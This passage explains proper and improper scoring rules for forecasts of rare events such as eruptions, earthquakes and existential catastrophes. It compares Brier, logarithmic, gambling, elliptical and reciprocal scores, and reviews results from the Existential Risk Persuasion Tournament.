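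### Brier and logarithmic scores for small probabilities

The next table compares the honest volcanologist with three people who give the same forecast every year. The last two columns show their total penalties after 500 quiet years with ten warnings.

| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score | Total Brier, quiet years | Total logarithmic, quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
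| Honest: 5% or 0% | 0.00095 | 0.0040 | 0.025 | 0.51 |
| Always 0.1% | 0.0010 | 0.0079 | 0.0005 | 0.50 |
| Always 1 in a million | 0.0010 | 0.0138 | almost 0 | 0.0005 |
| Always 0% | 0.0010 | infinite | 0 | 0 |

Under the logarithmic score, the honest forecaster's expected penalty is half that of someone who knows only the base rate. The logarithmic score is also fairer to the honest forecaster than the Brier score in years without an eruption. For small probabilities, the logarithmic penalty for a non-event is about equal to the probability itself, so a forecaster's total penalty is roughly the number of eruptions their forecasts implied. That is about 0.5 for both the honest forecaster and the one who always says 0.1%. The Brier score squares each probability, so the honest forecaster's total is 50 times the other's because the same risk is concentrated in ten years.

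No proper score can put the honest forecaster ahead of the cultist if the volcano never erupts, but the logarithmic score does show how weak the evidence from the quiet years is. The difference of 0.51 between their scores means the record was e^0.51, or about 1.7, times as likely if the cultist was right as if the honest forecaster was. Someone who initially found them equally credible should now give the cultist's view a probability of about 63%. That is not enough for the queen to dismiss the honest forecasters.

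A single eruption would permanently reverse the verdict, because the cultist's penalty would be infinite. But the honest forecaster takes the same risk by forecasting 0% in years without signs. MacKay recommends forbidding forecasts of 0%, following what statisticians call Cromwell's rule.

Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, compare the two scores for an earthquake with a true probability of 0.1%. This is similar to the probability that a model gave for a strong earthquake near L'Aquila shortly before the 2009 disaster. Since the expected Brier score depends on the absolute error, a forecast of 0% does better than any forecast above 0.2%. The logarithmic score depends more on relative errors. If the true chance is 0.1%, the extra expected penalties for a tenfold error are:

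| Forecast | Extra Brier penalty | Extra logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0000008 | 0.0014 |
| 1% | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |

The Brier score penalizes the overestimate 100 times as much as the underestimate, while the logarithmic score penalizes it only about five times as much. In a simulation based on a five-year earthquake forecast for Italy, Serafini and colleagues found that probabilities a thousand times too low got a better expected Brier score than probabilities four times too high. The logarithmic score reversed this ranking. Serafini and colleagues suggest that the logarithmic score may suit forecasts used for alarms, where overconfidence can put lives at risk.

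Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, also recommend the logarithmic score for forecasts of extreme events, but oppose a score that deliberately penalises underestimates more heavily than overestimates. They worry that such a score would damage forecasters' credibility. They think forecasters should give policymakers unbiased probabilities and let them decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Their argument is good only against improper scores.

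MacKay gives an example of a proper asymmetric score for earthquakes and volcanic eruptions. A forecaster who announces a probability q receives 1 − q each time, plus ln q, which is negative, if the event happens. If one point is worth a year's pay, the honest volcanologist would lose 5% of a year's pay for each warning and another three years' pay in an eruption. Someone who always gave a probability of 1 in a million would lose about 14 years' pay in an eruption, but has only a 4% chance of seeing one in a 40-year career. The penalty would also be hard to collect if the eruption killed both the volcanologist and the queen.

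### A betting score that rewards the wrong forecast

Seismologists have also used a *parimutuel gambling score*, which works like betting on horses. The forecasters bet on whether an earthquake will happen in a given place and period, and those who put more on the actual outcome win money from the others. If p̄ is the average forecast, someone who forecasts p wins

p/p̄ − 1 if there is an earthquake, and (1 − p)/(1 − p̄) − 1 if there isn't.

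The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, which runs forecasting experiments around the world, has used this score to rank models. Serafini and colleagues proved that it is improper when three or more forecasters compete. Suppose the true chance is 0.1%:

| Forecast | Expected winnings |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00033 |
| 0.1% (correct) | 0.00008 |
| 0.3% | −0.00042 |

The average forecast is 0.13%, which is too high, so betting against an earthquake is profitable. The person who says 0% bets most heavily against it and wins about four times as much as the person with the correct probability. If the average were too low, exaggerating the risk would be profitable instead.

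The score is proper when only two forecasters compete directly. But it becomes misleading again if researchers rank models by their winnings against the same reference model. If the true chance is 0.1% and the reference model forecasts 0.4%, the best strategy is to forecast 0%.

### Pooling many rare events

A single volcano erupts too rarely to test a forecaster's skill, but a hundred similar volcanoes would provide as much evidence in a year as one would in a century. Earthquake researchers do something like this by dividing a region into thousands of small cells and scoring a forecast for each.

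Serafini and colleagues calculated how well scores would identify the better of two models across 10,000 cells, each with a 0.1% chance of an earthquake. One model gives the correct probability and the other gives a third of it. Researchers declare a winner only if a confidence interval for the difference in scores excludes zero. The gambling score uses a reference forecast of 0.5%.

| Score | No clear winner | Correct model wins | Wrong model wins |
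|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 79% | 21% | 0.05% |
| Logarithmic | 70% | 30% | 0.05% |
| Gambling, against a reference | 67% | under 0.01% | 33% |

Even when ten earthquakes are expected, the proper scores usually fail to distinguish two models whose probabilities differ by a factor of three, though they hardly ever lead to choosing the wrong model.

Judging a forecaster's skill takes far fewer questions when the events are about as likely as not. MacKay calculates that over 100 such questions, someone whose probabilities are off by ten percentage points has a 16% chance of beating a person who knows the true probabilities. Over 400 questions, the chance falls to 2%. This is a reason to test people on less extreme events, but somebody who can tell 50% from 60% may not be able to tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000.

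Pooling also works less well if the events are related. As Serafini and colleagues note, earthquakes cluster in space and time, so 10,000 cells provide less evidence than 10,000 independent cases. The problem is worse for global disasters. If forecasters give the chance of a severe epidemic in each of 100 countries, one pandemic could determine most of the outcomes at once.

### Scoring early signs

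Karger and colleagues also want to score forecasts of early warning signs, such as the naval skirmishes in the South China Sea that Tetlock mentioned in his reply to Taleb. Events that are both informative and reasonably likely are hard to find. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the risk of human extinction, but it is so unlikely that forecasters would almost never learn anything from asking about it. Skirmishes are much more likely but are weaker evidence about the risk of extinction.

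To choose questions, they would ask skilled forecasters for the probability of the catastrophe X if an early event A happens and if it doesn't. A question's *evidence ratio* is

|average P(X if A) − average P(X if not A)| / (ε + average standard deviation),

where the standard deviations measure how much the forecasters disagree in each case and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For example, forecasters might put the chance of nuclear war at 6% on average after a skirmish and 4% otherwise, with a standard deviation of one percentage point in both cases. The ratio is then about 2. The ratio for a question about who will win baseball's World Series would be close to zero.

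This would help remove irrelevant questions, but it measures what forecasters believe about the connection between A and X, and they could all be wrong. If everyone on the queen's island thought red sunsets preceded eruptions, a question about sunsets would get a high ratio. Someone could score very well by predicting sunsets without knowing anything about volcanoes. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how quickly the links between early signs and later outcomes fade.

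### Rewarding people who break with the consensus

An early warning of an eruption is valuable when everyone else puts the chance at 0.1%. A special prize for correct warnings of disasters would encourage such warnings, but it would also encourage exaggeration because, like judging forecasters only on disasters that happened, it would not penalize false alarms.

MacKay proposes a proper alternative, the *elliptical score*, which one can adjust to the average forecast of the crowd. Someone who agrees with the crowd gets 1 point whatever happens. If the crowd says 0.1%, the other scores are:

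| Forecast | Eruption | No eruption |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.0005 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 27.1 | 0.52 |

A person who believes the chance is 5% therefore expects 1.8 points for saying so, compared with 1 point for repeating the consensus. Relative to someone who always says 0%, one eruption makes up for about 56 warnings with no eruption, compared with 39 under the Brier score. But the verifier should leave a person's own forecast out of the crowd's average, or people could change how they are scored by changing what they announce.

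Even under the elliptical score, the dissenter is almost five points behind after ten warnings with no eruption. An organisation that dismisses people with poor scores may lose the dissenter before an eruption gives them a chance to be right.

### Predicting other forecasters

Karger and colleagues' most unusual proposal is *reciprocal scoring*, which doesn't require waiting for the event. The organisers randomly divide highly accurate forecasters into teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. If both teams expect the other to think carefully and honestly, each team's best strategy should be to look for the right answer itself. Even for questions about 2050, teams can find out within days how well they predicted each other's forecasts.

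In their own earlier experiments, forecasts made this way were often as accurate as ordinary forecasts of the same events. They also suggest using the method to evaluate explanations and policies. In one illustration, which uses effect sizes they admit are guesswork, ordinary expert advice reduces a 10% risk of extinction to 8%, while their full set of methods reduces it to 5.7%.

The main weakness of reciprocal scoring, as its developers acknowledge, is that forecasters can agree and still be wrong. If everyone on two teams wrongly believed that a volcano couldn't erupt, the teams would predict each other's forecasts perfectly. A volcanologist among them who knew better would get the best score by predicting that everyone else would say 0%. Choosing people with good records on ordinary questions makes this less likely, but they can still share a mistake about catastrophes. Reciprocal scoring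 may therefore be better at reducing careless errors than at finding a forecaster who has noticed something the others missed.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In his dispute with Taleb, Tetlock had hoped that tournaments on existential risks would show how far forecasting skill extends. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, roughly half superforecasters and half specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics.

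*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that participants first made their own forecasts and then joined online groups with the same type of participant. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and tested bonuses for predicting other people's forecasts.

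The median forecasts, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, were:

| Event by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |

The two sides disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views during four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

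Participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities for every catastrophe and extinction risk. If reciprocal scoring identifies good judgement, this supports the lower estimates. But people with unusually high estimates may have found it harder to guess what others would forecast.

The specialists may also have been unrepresentative of their fields. According to comments on the announcement, 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about extinction. In a survey of the public cited in another comment, asking for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. The wording probably had less effect on the tournament's participants, who had more practice with probabilities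 or had already thought about the risks. But tiny probabilities in a forecaster's record may still partly reflect how the organisers asked the question.

### Were the more accurate forecasters less worried?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a statistically insignificant gap. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

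The superforecasters generally expected less change than the specialists did, which hurt them on AI but helped them on climate technology:

| Question | Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four measures of AI progress | faster than most expected | gave the outcomes 24.6% on average | gave them 9.7% on average |
| Cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity, 2024 | $7.50/kg | $3.50/kg | $4.50/kg |
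| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | 0.01 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.32 million tonnes |

One of the AI questions was about gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. The logarithmic penalties for these forecasts are 3.8 and 2.5, so even a rare event that most people did not expect can show who was less wrong.

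Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, or another that extended the current trend. The Institute attributes this partly to questions about unlikely events that didn't happen. Such questions give the simple rules the same advantage that the cultists had over the honest volcanologists, so failing to beat them doesn't show that the forecasters' warnings were worthless. The median of the participants' forecasts did better than individuals by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the trend rule.

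The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Short-term accuracy therefore didn't show whose views on catastrophe to trust, which the organisers had hoped it would.

This is good evidence that neither side of the debate is much better at forecasting, but it doesn't rule out a modest relationship. Even if all 169 people answered every question, a correlation would have to be at least about 0.15 to be statistically significant, and luck has a large effect on scores based on 38 questions, which makes any real correlation look smaller. The questions may also have tested the wrong skill, since people who are good at predicting the price of hydrogen may be little better than others at estimating the chance of nuclear war.

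The questions that end in 2030 should provide better evidence. For instance, both groups expected about two international public health emergencies by then, each with at least 10,000 deaths. Such events are serious but common enough to test people's probabilities.

No future result will settle the disagreement about extinction in this way. If humanity goes extinct before 2100, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If humanity survives, the forecasters who said 1% will get better scores than those who said 6%, but this will be only weak evidence for the lower estimate, which makes survival just 1.05 times as likely (0.99/0.94) as the higher one does.
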